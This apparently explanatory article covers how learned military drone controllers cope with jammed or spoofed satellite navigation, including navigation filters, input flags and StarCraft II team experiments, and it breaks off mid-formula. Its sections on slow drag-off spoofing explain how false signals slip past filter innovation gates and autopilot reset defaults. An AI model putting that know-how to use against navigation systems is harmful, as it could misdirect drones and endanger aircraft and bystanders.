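# Learned military controllers when satellite navigation is jammed

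## Satellite positioning, jamming and learned policies

A learned controller steers a drone, vehicle or vessel with a function that a computer has tuned by trial and error, usually in simulation, whereas a conventional controller follows rules that engineers wrote. The simulation can give the controller an exact position at every moment. In the field, the position usually comes from satellite navigation (GNSS), which includes the American GPS, Russia's GLONASS, China's BeiDou and Europe's Galileo. In a war, somebody is likely to be interfering with the satellite signals, and the controller's response depends partly on the radio receiver and partly on what the controller encountered in training.

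### How a receiver finds its position

Every navigation satellite continuously broadcasts the time and its own position. The receiver compares the time of sending with its own clock and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. *How Do You Measure Your Location Using GPS?*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the procedure for the 31 GPS satellites, which orbit about 20,200 kilometres up.

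Three distances would be enough if the receiver's clock were perfect. The satellites carry atomic clocks that keep time to within three billionths of a second, or about a metre of light travel. A phone or a small drone carries a much cheaper clock, and an error of one microsecond makes every distance wrong by 300 metres. The receiver therefore treats its own clock error as one more unknown. For each satellite *i* at a known position *sᵢ* it has one equation:

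measured distanceᵢ = |*r* − *sᵢ*| + *c* · *b*

Here *r* is the receiver's position (three numbers), *b* its clock error and *c* the speed of light. Solving for four unknowns takes four equations, so the receiver needs four satellites in view, according to Scientific American. The solution gives an ordinary user's position to within about five metres and the time to within a microsecond.

Satellite positioning is vulnerable to jamming because its signals are very weak when they reach the ground. A satellite transmits at about 30 watts, and the signal shrinks by a factor of about 10¹⁸ on the way down, according to *GNSS compared to terrestrial signals*, a set of slides hosted by the UN's space office, UNOOSA. The signal arrives below the natural background noise. A receiver can still pick it out because its software holds a copy of the code that the satellite sends, but there is very little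 margin. Received power falls with the square of the distance. A 30-watt transmitter 20 kilometres away is about a thousand times closer than the satellite, so its signal arrives about a million times stronger. This figure ignores antennas and terrain, which can change it a great deal.

Field measurements show the same imbalance. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, reproduces evidence from six states around the Baltic. They recorded interfering signals between −120 and −80 dBm, and satellite signals between −160 and −130 dBm. An increase of ten units on that scale means ten times the power, so the weakest interference was ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal, and the strongest interference was a hundred thousand times as strong. GAO's *Defense Navigation Capabilities*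 (2021), from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that smaller militaries can obtain jamming equipment. A newer military GPS signal, M-code, resists jamming better but needs special receivers.

### Jamming, spoofing and the operator's radio link

Jamming drowns the satellite signal in radio noise, so the receiver gives no usable position. Spoofing substitutes false satellite signals, so the receiver solves its four equations correctly but gets the wrong position. IATA, the airlines' trade association, rates spoofing as the greater danger to aircraft in its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). A jammed receiver fails immediately and visibly, whereas a spoofed one may keep supplying a false position without any cockpit warning. The same difference matters for software, which lacks a pilot's common sense. A programmer can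 write a rule for a missing position, but a false position has the same format as a true one and will not trigger that rule unless something else on board contradicts it.

According to ICAO, a spoofer at Rostov in southern Russia affected 293 flights between November 2024 and February 2025. The aircraft reported positions on a circular path around the city while they were somewhere else. Drones are vulnerable to the same kind of interference. Militarnyi's *Russian Electronic Warfare Units in Kaliningrad Are Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Toward Finland* relays press reports that false signals sent Ukrainian drones off course towards Finland and the Baltic states. The effects can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found a significant number of cases in which an airliner's receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover, which is longer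 than many small drones can stay in the air.

Jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator cuts off commands and video but does not affect the satellite receiver. Some drones trail an optical fibre back to the operator, and the Atlantic Council points out that they have no radio link to jam. A satellite receiver on such a drone would still fail if satellite navigation were jammed. A pilot with a working video picture can often manage without satellite positioning by recognising roads and rivers.

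The two kinds of attack are related. *Navigating Without GPS*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, argues that dependence on position grows with autonomy, because as the operator does less, the radio link carries less but onboard navigation must become more precise and update more often. If so, an army that responds to link jamming with more autonomous drones would make those drones more dependent on their source of position data. That seems right for long flights along a planned route, but less clearly so for a short final stretch in which the camera can already see the destination.

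### Interference in and around war zones

The best counts come from civil aviation, because airliners automatically broadcast the quality of their position fix. In the airspace of Poland, Sweden, Finland and the three Baltic states, ICAO reports 23,438 affected flights for January 2025 and 41,282 for April. The affected share rose from about 7.5% of flights in May 2024 to about 27.4% in April 2025, and in some of these areas it passed 42%. The six states traced the sources to Russian territory, including Kaliningrad and St Petersburg, and the ICAO Assembly accepted that finding, according to the Latvian Civil Aviation Agency.

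The rate of GPS loss among airlines that share flight data with IATA doubled from 28.1 events per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 57.1 in 2025. Nearly all of the rise came by 2024, when the rate was 56.1, though the 2025 figure is provisional and late reports may raise it. The EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, told the European Parliament in 2025 that about 40% of civil flights in Europe take place in affected zones, according to the Bulgarian news agency BTA. That figure counts every flight through such a zone, whether or not the aircraft lost its signal there.

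The sharpest recent episode at sea followed the outbreak of fighting around Iran at the end of February 2026. According to the Belfer Center, interference disrupted satellite navigation on more than a thousand commercial vessels in a single day in March. On 6 March the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026), which advises merchant shipping, described significant interference across the Strait of Hormuz approaches, the Gulf of Oman and the Arabian Gulf, and frequent GPS blackouts and false coordinates near naval groups in the eastern Mediterranean. By 3 May JMIC was describing the interference around Hormuz as sporadic and lower than in March. Levels can evidently change within weeks, and interference also appears in new areas. IATA and ALTA's *GNSS Signal Interference LATAM-CAR Region* (2026) reports a significant increase since September 2025 over Venezuela, Colombia, Panama, Mexico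 and the Caribbean. EASA and EUROCONTROL base their *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) on the assumption that interference will persist for the foreseeable future.

These figures all count bystanders. An airliner at cruising height is in direct line of sight of transmitters hundreds of kilometres away, while a drone at the front flies low and may be very close to a jammer. The figures are therefore good evidence that interference is common and lasting, but a poor measure of the interference a military drone encounters.

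### A drone that steers by coordinates

Suppose a small drone has to fly to a given point on a flat map. Several times a second, its software receives an observation made up of four numbers, the east and north coordinates of the drone and of the goal. The software returns an action, which is a heading and a speed. The function that maps observations to actions is the policy, usually a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable weights.

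Nobody writes the policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, as Mohanty and Gao (2024), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Improving Global Navigation Satellite Systems*, set it out, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards or penalties, and updates its policy so as to raise the total over time. For the drone, the designer might take off one point for each second in the air, give 100 points for arrival and take off 100 for a crash. The first flights are random wandering. After each batch the training algorithm shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than usual become more likely, and eventually the policy flies more or less straight to the goal. In symbols, training looks for the policy that makes the expected value of

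*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

as large as possible, where *rₜ* is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less.

The drone may need a great many flights to learn a good policy, so training normally takes place in simulation, where crashes do no damage and thousands of copies can fly at once. The simulator already stores the drone's true position, and the easiest option is to copy it directly into the observation. If the designer does that in every flight, training never rewards the policy for coping without that information.

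For example, a drone might be at (2, 3), in kilometres, with its goal at (5, 7). A trained policy has in effect learned to subtract the drone's position from the goal's and fly along the difference, 3 kilometres east and 4 north. If a spoofer shifts the reported position 4 kilometres north, the observation puts the drone at (2, 7) and the difference becomes 3 kilometres due east. The drone flies that far and stops at (5, 3), 4 kilometres short of the goal, while every number in its observation indicates a successful arrival. Under jamming, the two position numbers have no value, and the drone's behaviour depends on what the surrounding software writes in their place.

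Theorists distinguish the observation from the state, which is the full true situation of the drone and its surroundings. A problem is partially observable when the observation omits something about the state that matters for choosing an action. Jamming makes the example partially observable because it removes the drone's own coordinates. A drone west of the goal and a drone east of it then receive the same observation, the coordinates of the goal. The first should fly east and the second west, but a policy that uses only the present observation must treat both alike, however much it is trained.

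How much a policy can do without the satellite signal depends heavily on what else its observation contains. A policy that retains the last good position and its own movements since then can estimate where the drone is, with an error that grows over time. A camera also helps if the ground below has recognisable features.

### Where position enters a military system

The obvious use of satellite positioning is to follow a route. As in the example, the system compares its own coordinates with the next point on the flight plan, so an error in position becomes an equal error in the path.

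A group of drones also needs to locate its own members. According to GAO, losing GPS makes it difficult to coordinate movement and to know where friendly and hostile units are. Typically each drone broadcasts its coordinates, and the others subtract their own to find its relative position. If every drone had the same offset, the subtraction would cancel it, and the formation would hold together while drifting off course. The errors do not cancel when some drones lose their position and others keep it. Spoofing can be worse, because a single false transmitter tends to give every receiver it captures the same position, so teammates spread over several kilometres would appear to be in one spot.

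A drone also needs its own position to report where it has found something. The camera gives the object's direction and perhaps its distance, and the software adds these to the drone's coordinates to place the object on a map, so any error in the drone's position carries over in full to the reported location. The Belfer Center gives the example of a long-range reconnaissance drone without a reliable position, whose images can be matched only to an area of ground too large to be useful. That failure is at least visible, whereas a spoofed drone would attach precise but wrong coordinates to a good picture, and a person or another machine might act on them.

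The last use of satellite positioning is to confine a drone to a permitted area. Designers can have software check the drone's coordinates against a stored boundary and block any action that would cross it. Under spoofing, the drone can leave the area even when this software works as designed, because the coordinates it checks are false. Under jamming, the software needs a rule, set in advance, for whether an unknown position counts as inside or outside the area.

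### Learned policies and learned modules

The drone in the example has a fully learned policy, so its weights alone determine how it turns observations into flight commands. Most of the machines that news reports call AI drones are designed differently. A conventional autopilot, with rules and equations that engineers wrote, keeps the aircraft level and follows waypoints, while a learned module does one job, such as recognising an object in the camera image or matching the ground below to a stored map. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*, an event at a Washington think tank, said that builders of small quadcopters can attach a module with a chip and sometimes a camera to add autonomous navigation and control over the last stretch of the flight. In March 2025 CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* judged that fielded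 systems used AI only partially, to improve certain functions rather than to provide full autonomy.

There is at least one likely exception. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. It bases this on captured examples, in which Ukrainian technicians found no parts for an operator's link but enough computing power for perception and decision software. Even a fully autonomous drone may not have a policy that is learned throughout, because hand-written rules could connect its learned parts, and the hardware does not show whether the V2U works this way.

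The two designs fail differently. In a conventional autopilot, the position estimate is a separate quantity that engineers can inspect, test and replace with one from another source, and the program usually contains an explicit rule for what to do without one, such as hover or land. In a fully learned policy, the dependence on position is somewhere in the weights, and the policy is unprepared for missing positions unless its training included them. Research often uses intermediate designs, in which a learned policy picks the next waypoint and an ordinary autopilot flies there, and these have some of the problems of both. The difference also limits how far evidence about one design applies to the other, since experiments on learned policies take place largely in simulation and the wartime record is mostly about modules.

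When a learned policy does worse without the satellite signal, it may lack the information it needs to navigate, or it may have that information but not have learned to use it when the signal is missing. The drone in the example could not find its goal over open sea, however well it was trained, if it had no memory of its last position and nothing below to recognise. Over a town, with a working camera, it might have had all the information it needed and still flown in circles because it had never encountered a missing coordinate in training. The two failures can look identical from the outside, but only the second is a reason to retrain the policy, so it matters how much of the loss comes from each.

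## What a policy receives when the signal fails

On most drones, a navigation filter processes the receiver's output before it reaches the policy, so jamming the receiver does not simply leave a gap in the policy's observation.

### From the receiver to the policy

A navigation filter is a program that merges readings from several imperfect sensors into one running estimate of position, speed and orientation. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, runs a standard type called the extended Kalman filter. The filter reads the inertial measurement unit at least 100 times a second and adds up the readings to predict where the drone is now. This unit is a chip whose accelerometers measure acceleration and whose gyroscopes measure rotation. Satellite fixes arrive less often. *BLENDS* (Cohen and Klein, 2026) used recordings from a quadrotor that took 200 inertial readings and received five fixes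 each second. With each fix, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the measured position.

The drone in the earlier example was at (2, 3), in kilometres, with its goal at (5, 7). Its receiver reports a latitude and longitude. The filter combines them with the inertial prediction and converts the result to a flat local map. PX4 sets the origin of that map automatically when it first uses a satellite fix, so (0, 0) is often close to the take-off point. More software then compares the estimate with the goal. Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, describe this step for a learned policy connected to PX4:

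distance = |goal − estimated position|

relative direction = direction from estimated position to goal − drone's heading

The policy receives these two numbers and a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance. For a drone facing north in the example, the numbers are 5 kilometres and 37 degrees to the right. The policy never receives the coordinates themselves, but an error in them changes both numbers.

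After the signal fails, the policy may receive zeros, the last good value, an inertial estimate that drifts, or a false position from a spoofer. The software's designers choose among the first three.

### Zeros and frozen values

A neural network needs a number in every input, so when the signal fails, the easiest choice for a programmer is to enter zeros. In *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sur, Raghavan and colleagues (2024) trained teams of simulated units in the strategy game StarCraft II and set both GPS coordinates of a jammed unit to zero.

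Filling in zeros is a problem because (0, 0) is also a real place on the map. If the software writes zeros for the example drone's coordinates, the difference to the goal becomes 5 kilometres east and 7 north, wherever the drone really is. From (2, 3) the resulting heading is nearly right, but the drone passes about 120 metres from the goal and keeps going, because the goal always appears to be 8.6 kilometres ahead. From (8, 3) the drone should fly north-west but flies north-east instead. Replacing the distance to the goal with zero would be even more misleading, because a distance of zero means that the drone has arrived.

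Freezing the last good value works better at first than substituting zeros. With its position input stuck at (2, 3), the drone sets off in the right direction but flies past the goal, because its estimate of the remaining distance never shrinks. The error grows faster at higher speeds, and at 15 metres a second it reaches 900 metres after a minute. Both problems also occur in patient records. *Classification of postoperative surgical site infections from blood measurements with missing data* (2017) notes that zeros add a strong bias to the data, and that carrying the last value forward assumes nothing has changed since.

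Sur and colleagues also use zeros for units that are dead or out of sight, and for messages that jamming has blocked. A network can partly interpret these zeros because each visible unit's entry includes its health and type. A living unit has more than zero health, so an all-zero entry means that the unit is either dead or out of sight, but doesn't show which. The two GPS coordinates have no accompanying value to show whether they are missing.

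### Validity flags

A validity flag is an extra input that is 1 when the position is usable and 0 when it is not, so the drone in the corner sends the policy (0, 0, 1) and the jammed drone sends (0, 0, 0). *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), a theoretical paper on decisions with missing data, makes the same distinction. It defines a separate symbol for missing values and uses a list of ones and zeros to record which values are present.

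More training cannot fully replace the flag. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that decide which measurement to take next, such as the next test for a patient, when the training records have gaps. In its example, taking two measurements in sequence gives the right answer every time if the second is available and half the time if it is missing. A learner without any record of the gaps averages the two cases and values the sequence at 1 − *p*/2, where *p* is the chance of a gap. If *p* is above one half, the learner prefers a shortcut that is right only three-quarters of the time, and unlimited training data does not correct the mistake. The gaps in this problem occur only in training, so the numbers do not apply to a jammed drone. A drone's policy without a flag still averages two cases, because it receives the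 same observation when the drone is in the corner as when it is jammed.

A drone is almost never at exactly (0, 0), though, so the pair of zeros could itself serve as a flag. Some evidence suggests that networks can learn this. *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016) tested recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, on hospital records. The networks did better when gaps were filled with zeros than with estimated values, possibly because they had learned to treat values very close to zero as missing. Explicit flags still improved the recurrent networks on every measure, and the best model used both zeros and flags.

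If GPS worked throughout a policy's training, replacing the lost position with zeros or adding a flag for signal loss will not help. The coordinates (0, 0) appeared in training only as a corner of the map, if at all, so the policy gives a jammed drone whatever action suits that corner. Adding a flag after training changes little, because training never tuned the weights attached to it.

The experiment closest to flying is in *Decision Transformer under Random Frame Dropping* (2023), which withheld observations at random from a learned controller. Filling the gaps with zeros worked little better than leaving the controller unmodified, though it beat using a learned "missing" symbol. The paper attributes this to zeros letting the controller clearly read another input, the time since the last observation. The result only weakly supports using zeros, but it suggests that the age of the last fix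 is worth supplying. At 15 metres a second, a drone is within 30 metres of its last fix after two seconds but could be 1.8 kilometres away after two minutes, and a yes-or-no flag would not distinguish the two cases.

Theory therefore supports using flags on jammed drones, but the evidence is indirect. Flags also don't help against successful spoofing, because the flag stays at 1.

### Inertial drift

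A filter that gets no fixes can continue on inertial navigation alone. The prediction step runs as before, the correction step stops, and the errors accumulate. In the simplest case the accelerometer has a constant error *b*, called a bias. After a time *t*,

speed error = *b* · *t*

position error = ½ · *b* · *t*²

An accelerometer bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, gives a speed error of 0.6 m/s and a position error of 18 metres after one minute. After ten minutes the speed error is 6 m/s and the position error is 1.8 kilometres. Ten times the duration gives a hundred times the position error, so a test with a short outage is a poor guide to performance in a long one.

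The quality of the sensor matters just as much. VectorNav's *What is an Inertial Navigation System?*, a guide from a manufacturer, lists typical biases by grade, and the formula turns them into distances:

| Sensor grade | Accelerometer bias (thousandths of gravity) | Error after one minute | Error after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | 10 | 177 m | 17.7 km |
| Industrial | 1 | 18 m | 1.8 km |
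| Tactical | 0.1 | 1.8 m | 177 m |
| Navigation | 0.01 | 18 cm | 18 m |

Real systems can do better than this. PX4's filter estimates the accelerometer bias during flight and subtracts it, so if satellite navigation has been working well, only the remaining error and later changes in the bias add to the position error. On fixed-wing aircraft, the filter can also combine airspeed measurements with its latest estimate of the wind. If the wind estimate is wrong by a steady 1 metre a second, the position error is 60 metres after one minute and 600 metres after ten. This error is larger than in the 0.01 m/s² case at first but much smaller later, because it doesn't grow with the square of time.

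The drone's estimated speed is never exactly right when the signal disappears, and this error adds to the drift. PX4 gives 0.2 metres a second as a typical accuracy for a satellite receiver's speed, and an error of that size adds 12 metres in a minute. Gyroscope errors usually add more. USAFA ECE's course text *Block 2 — Inertial Error Growth and State Propagation* explains that an error in the drone's estimated tilt makes part of gravity look like sideways acceleration. One degree of tilt error produces 0.17 m/s², seventeen times the bias in the example, and about 300 metres of position error after a minute. On very long flights the Earth's curvature turns some of this growth into a slow oscillation, but small drones don't fly long enough to benefit.

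The measured figures are similar. Woodman (2007), in *An introduction to inertial navigation*, found an average error of more than 150 metres after 60 seconds with a small commercial unit, mostly because of gyroscope noise. Adding magnetometers, which limit the orientation error by sensing the Earth's magnetic field, reduced the average to about 5 metres. Cohen and Klein withheld satellite fixes for ten seconds in each of two recorded quadrotor flights, and the ordinary filter's typical position errors were 5.3 and 3.2 metres. Those figures cover each whole flight and include the normal error of satellite navigation, so the ten seconds without a signal evidently added little error.

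A drifting estimate is hard for a policy to distinguish from a good one because it changes smoothly and agrees with the drone's recent movements. The filter keeps a running measure of its uncertainty, but a policy can use that measure only if the observation includes it.

### Relative and global coordinates

A global coordinate gives a place on the map, while a relative coordinate gives a distance and direction from the drone. Relative coordinates are safer under jamming only if the software obtains them without satellites. In Jung and colleagues' system, the direction to the goal is relative, but the software calculates it from the satellite-based estimate. A camera or radio that measures the distance to a neighbour directly does not need satellites.

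In Sur and colleagues' simulation, each unit receives the distance and relative coordinates of every other unit within its sight range, and these numbers remain correct when jamming sets its GPS coordinates to zero. A jammed unit can therefore still keep its distance from a teammate or move towards something it sees. It has more trouble using other units' reports. If a distant teammate reports an object 1,200 metres away on a certain bearing, the jammed unit can locate the object only if it can work out where the teammate is relative to itself.

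Small delivery drones may have no direct view of their neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) models drones that detect each other only through radio broadcasts of their GPS positions. Each drone's policy receives a table with one row for the drone itself and one for each neighbour. Every row relies on a drone's satellite receiver, so interference over the area can corrupt the whole table at once.

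Direct measurements between drones also cannot detect every kind of spoofing. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (Park and Yoo, 2026) considers a swarm 90 metres wide that measures its own shape to within about 10 centimetres using radio ranging and air pressure. Spoofing that shifts every drone's reported position equally leaves the reported shape unchanged, so comparing relative positions cannot reveal it.

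Park and Yoo did find a trace of the spoofing in the receivers' raw measurements. A false transmitter 5 kilometres away is so close that its signal reaches the edge of the swarm later than a satellite's would, by the time light takes to travel 20 centimetres. In simulation, 16 drones that pooled their raw measurements detected the spoofing in 13% to 60% of ten-second periods of straight flight, and in every period when the swarm was turning and the receivers measured speed very precisely. The receiver discards these timings when it computes a position, so a policy that gets only coordinates could not learn this kind of detection, however much it was trained.

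### The innovation test

The filter has a check of its own. Before it uses a satellite fix, it compares the fix with the position it has just predicted from the inertial sensors. Engineers call the difference the innovation. A large innovation is suspicious, but how large depends on how uncertain the prediction and the fix are. Jung and Yoon (2025), in *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor*, give the usual test ratio:

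*T* = (*z* − *ẑ*)² / (*S* · *G*²)

Here *z* is the measured position along one axis, *ẑ* the predicted position, and *S* the expected variance of the difference between them. *G*, the gate, is the number of standard deviations the designer will tolerate. The filter rejects the fix if *T* is greater than 1.

Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 3 metres and the fix one of 4 metres. The variances add, so *S* = 9 + 16 = 25, and the standard deviation of the difference is 5 metres. With a gate of 5, the filter accepts any fix within 25 metres of the prediction. A fix 30 metres away has a test ratio of 900/625, or 1.44, so the filter discards it. A fix 10 metres away has a ratio of 0.16, so the filter accepts it and moves its estimate towards the fix by 9/25 of the difference, or 3.6 metres. In normal flight with good sensors the ratio stays below 0.3, according to *EKF2 Estimation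 System*, part of the manual for ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot.

The test works well against a sudden jump, at least for a few seconds. If the disagreement lasts, either the satellite fix or the filter's own drifting prediction could be wrong. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* explains that the filter usually resets its position to the satellite fix after about seven seconds. A separate safety function may act first, and by default it lands a drone that is in an autonomous mode. PX4's default mode also treats satellite navigation as generally reliable, and resets to it if no other source of position is in use. PX4 has a second mode for long-term loss of the signal, which avoids the reset as long as it has another source of position or speed. The defaults make sense for a hobby drone near a radio mast, where interference is brief, but near a front line they can let a spoofer steer the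 drone.

The test also becomes weaker during an outage. As the filter's uncertainty grows, *S* grows with it and the filter accepts larger differences. This wider tolerance is needed to accept the first true fix after a long period of drift, but it applies equally to false fixes. If the signals are already false when the drone starts up, PX4 has no earlier estimate to compare them with and cannot detect the fault.

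The policy may not receive any of this information. In Jung and colleagues' system, the observation does not include the test ratio, so the policy gets the same kind of input whether the filter has just accepted a fix by a wide margin or is about to reject one.

### Slow drag-off spoofing

A spoofer can avoid a sudden jump by starting with signals that match the true position and then gradually moving the false position away. Each false fix is close to the filter's prediction, so the filter accepts it and shifts its estimate a little. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the next false fix is also close to the prediction.

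If the false position in the example moves 20 centimetres per fix, at five fixes a second, and the filter corrects only position, the innovation settles at about 56 centimetres, far inside the 25-metre gate. After five minutes the estimate is wrong by 300 metres. The inertial sensors offer little protection because they also drift slowly. The filter uses satellite fixes to correct that drift, so it treats the growing disagreement as one more inertial error.

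In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) demonstrated the effect on a real aircraft at White Sands Missile Range in June 2012. The target, an unmodified Hornet Mini helicopter drone about 1.5 metres long, was hovering some 18 metres above the ground and 620 metres from the transmitter. The false signals initially matched the real ones to within metres. The team then introduced a false movement, the filter's estimate followed it, and the autopilot flew the other way to compensate. A safety pilot was standing by to prevent a crash.

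That drone's filter ignored the satellite measurement of height and relied on an altimeter, but it still used the satellite measurement of vertical speed. This let the team force the drone downwards. Removing position from a policy's inputs may fail in the same way if another input still depends on the satellite signal.

A natural defence is to add up small innovations over time, since a persistent bias in one direction is more suspicious than any single value, but this delays detection. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) cites an earlier method of this type that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which point the position was 75 metres out. Such a test also cannot detect a drift that is slow enough. *A Conditional Timing Protection Level* (2026) analyses a test for satellite clocks that subtracts a fixed allowance from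 each sample before adding it to the total. If the shift per sample is no larger than the allowance, the total does not build up and the alarm never sounds.

Designers cannot just make the allowance tiny, because authentic signals also produce innovations. *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices* (2026) describes a test in which three phones reliably flagged strong spoofing, but their innovations also rose when signals were weak or reflected off surroundings. *Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026) adds that errors in cities change in character and persist from one fix to the next. A persistent error in an authentic signal looks much like the start of a slow drag-off.

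### What simulated faults represent

Experiments with learned policies simplify all of this. Sur and colleagues set the coordinates to zero, which is a reasonable model of a system where the receiver feeds the policy directly and nothing else estimates position, but a poor one of a drone with a navigation filter. The filter would keep supplying a fairly good position for the first seconds or minutes, so zeros are too harsh early in an outage. They may also make the task too easy, because a policy can learn to recognise an exact pair of zeros more easily than drift.

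Cohen and Klein withhold satellite fixes from a real filter using recorded flights, which reproduces the sensor noise and drift. But the outage is unusually clean, because the signal is good until it disappears completely. *Autonomous Agricultural Tractor* (2026) reports a simulated 20-second outage but describes real degradation as gradual and intermittent. Its filter assumes that uncertainty grows at a constant rate, whereas real drift depends on temperature and vibration. According to the paper, the filter will probably be too cautious after short outages and overconfident after long ones, and an overconfident filter may reject the true signal when it returns.

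Zongo and colleagues model false positions as random events. At each one-second step, with probability *R*, an imaginary adversary replaces the observation with the most damaging one within fixed limits. The position limits are based on reported satellite errors in cities, where reflections cause errors of 10 to 60 metres, according to the paper. The model is harsher than real spoofing because the adversary can change every number in the observation separately and always picks the worst direction. It is milder in size and duration, because a real spoofer can move a reported position by kilometres and hold it there, while each step in the model is drawn independently. Even at *R* = 0.35, the highest level for which the paper reports near-zero collision rates, the chance that ten steps in a row are all false is about 3 in 100,000. A policy trained on this model is therefore exposed to many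 brief errors but almost no slow drag-offs, in which a spoofer gradually pulls the reported position away from the true one.

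## Policies trained with GPS and tested without it

Testing a policy without the satellite navigation it was trained with shows how much worse it performs, but not whether the remaining inputs contain too little information or the policy had not learned to use them. Training a second policy on the same task without the signal can distinguish between these causes. If the second policy does nearly as well as the original did with the signal, the remaining inputs must contain enough information for the task, and the original performed worse because it had not learned to rely on them.

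Sur and colleagues, at the research institute SRI and the US Army Research Laboratory, published such a comparison in November 2024. It fills one small table in a paper mainly about a way for unmanned vehicles to build a shared picture of a battlefield.

### Three battles in StarCraft II

In StarCraft II, armies of units fight on a map. In the experiment, a learned policy controls each friendly unit and fixed rules control the enemy. The measure of success is the win rate, the share of games the friendly side wins.

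In the air-ground reconnaissance scenario, one friendly aircraft and ten ground units must destroy a single enemy ground unit before time runs out, which takes all ten ground units. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same project, gives the starting positions. The aircraft and the enemy start together in one of the map's four corners, and the ground units start at random places across the map. The aircraft therefore sees the enemy at once, and the hard part is getting the ground units there.

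In the withdrawing attack, three friendly units face five enemies that would beat them in a straight fight. The scenario comes from *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), a standard set of test battles for comparing learning algorithms. The only way to win is to draw the enemies into a chase around the map, stay far enough ahead to avoid damage, and kill them one at a time, which players call kiting. Kiting is hard to learn because it takes at least 100 time steps, so the reward for doing it well arrives late.

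Army experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Moore, Georgia, designed TigerClaw, the most realistic of the three. A friendly force with tanks, mechanised infantry, mortars, scouts and helicopters faces an enemy battalion group around a dry valley with only four usable crossings. The friendly force wins by destroying 80% of the enemy group. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) describes how Army researchers adapted the game for such exercises by replacing the icons with standard military symbols and drawing new maps with more realistic terrain, visibility and weapon ranges.

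### How the units share what they see

Each unit observes the other units within its sight range, along with its own health, type and GPS coordinates. The sight range is 9 pixels in the two smaller scenarios and 30 in TigerClaw. The units do not observe the terrain.

At every time step each unit also sends its teammates a message of 32 numbers, and nobody decides in advance what the numbers mean. A small neural network, the encoder, compresses the unit's latest observation and last action into one part of the message. The other part summarises the messages the unit has received, so information can pass along a chain of units even when the two at the ends are out of range of each other.

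The receiver merges the incoming messages with an attention mechanism, a network layer that learns how much weight to give each message in a given situation. The units can repeat the exchange several times within one time step. A recurrent network combines the result with its memory of earlier messages, and a decoder turns that memory into an estimate of the position, health and weapon status of every unit in the battle, including enemies the receiver cannot see. Armies call this a common operational picture. Every unit holds its own copy, centred on itself, and a human commander can read it too.

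During training, the simulator supplies the true positions, and the training algorithm adjusts the networks to reduce the squared error of the decoded picture. The networks must learn to convert a teammate's report into the receiver's own frame of reference, because no engineer writes a rule for it. When both units have GPS, the conversion is a subtraction. Without GPS, the network must base it on something else, such as a chain of sightings that links the two units.

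The system can apparently predict units' positions without GPS, at least roughly. When Sur and colleagues trained it with no GPS on any unit, the error in the predicted positions fell below 0.05 in all three scenarios. That is a mean squared error on scaled coordinates, so the typical error could be as large as √0.05, or about 0.22 of the scale. Yu and colleagues equate an error of 0.05 in their version with roughly 6 pixels, for units that can see only 9 pixels. The later paper's abstract claims "less than 5% error", which therefore sounds more precise than it is.

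In air-ground reconnaissance, the win rate rose from 0.33 with one message round per time step to 0.97 with three. The number of rounds made little difference in TigerClaw (0.85 with one and 0.87 with three), and in the withdrawing attack three rounds did slightly worse than one (0.93 against 0.98). The three-round scores are identical to the with-GPS scores in the jamming test, so that test probably used three rounds.

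### Training the team with QMIX

The units learn with QMIX, a method for teams that share one reward. Each unit has a function *Q*(*o*, *a*) that estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* after observation *o*, and the unit picks the action with the highest value. The difficulty is that a win belongs to the whole team, so it is unclear which unit's actions deserve the credit. QMIX handles this with a central network that exists only during training. In its simplest version, the value of the team's joint action is a weighted sum:

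*Q*_team = θ₁(*s*) · *Q*(*o*₁, *a*₁) + θ₂(*s*) · *Q*(*o*₂, *a*₂) + … + θ_N(*s*) · *Q*(*o*_N, *a*_N)

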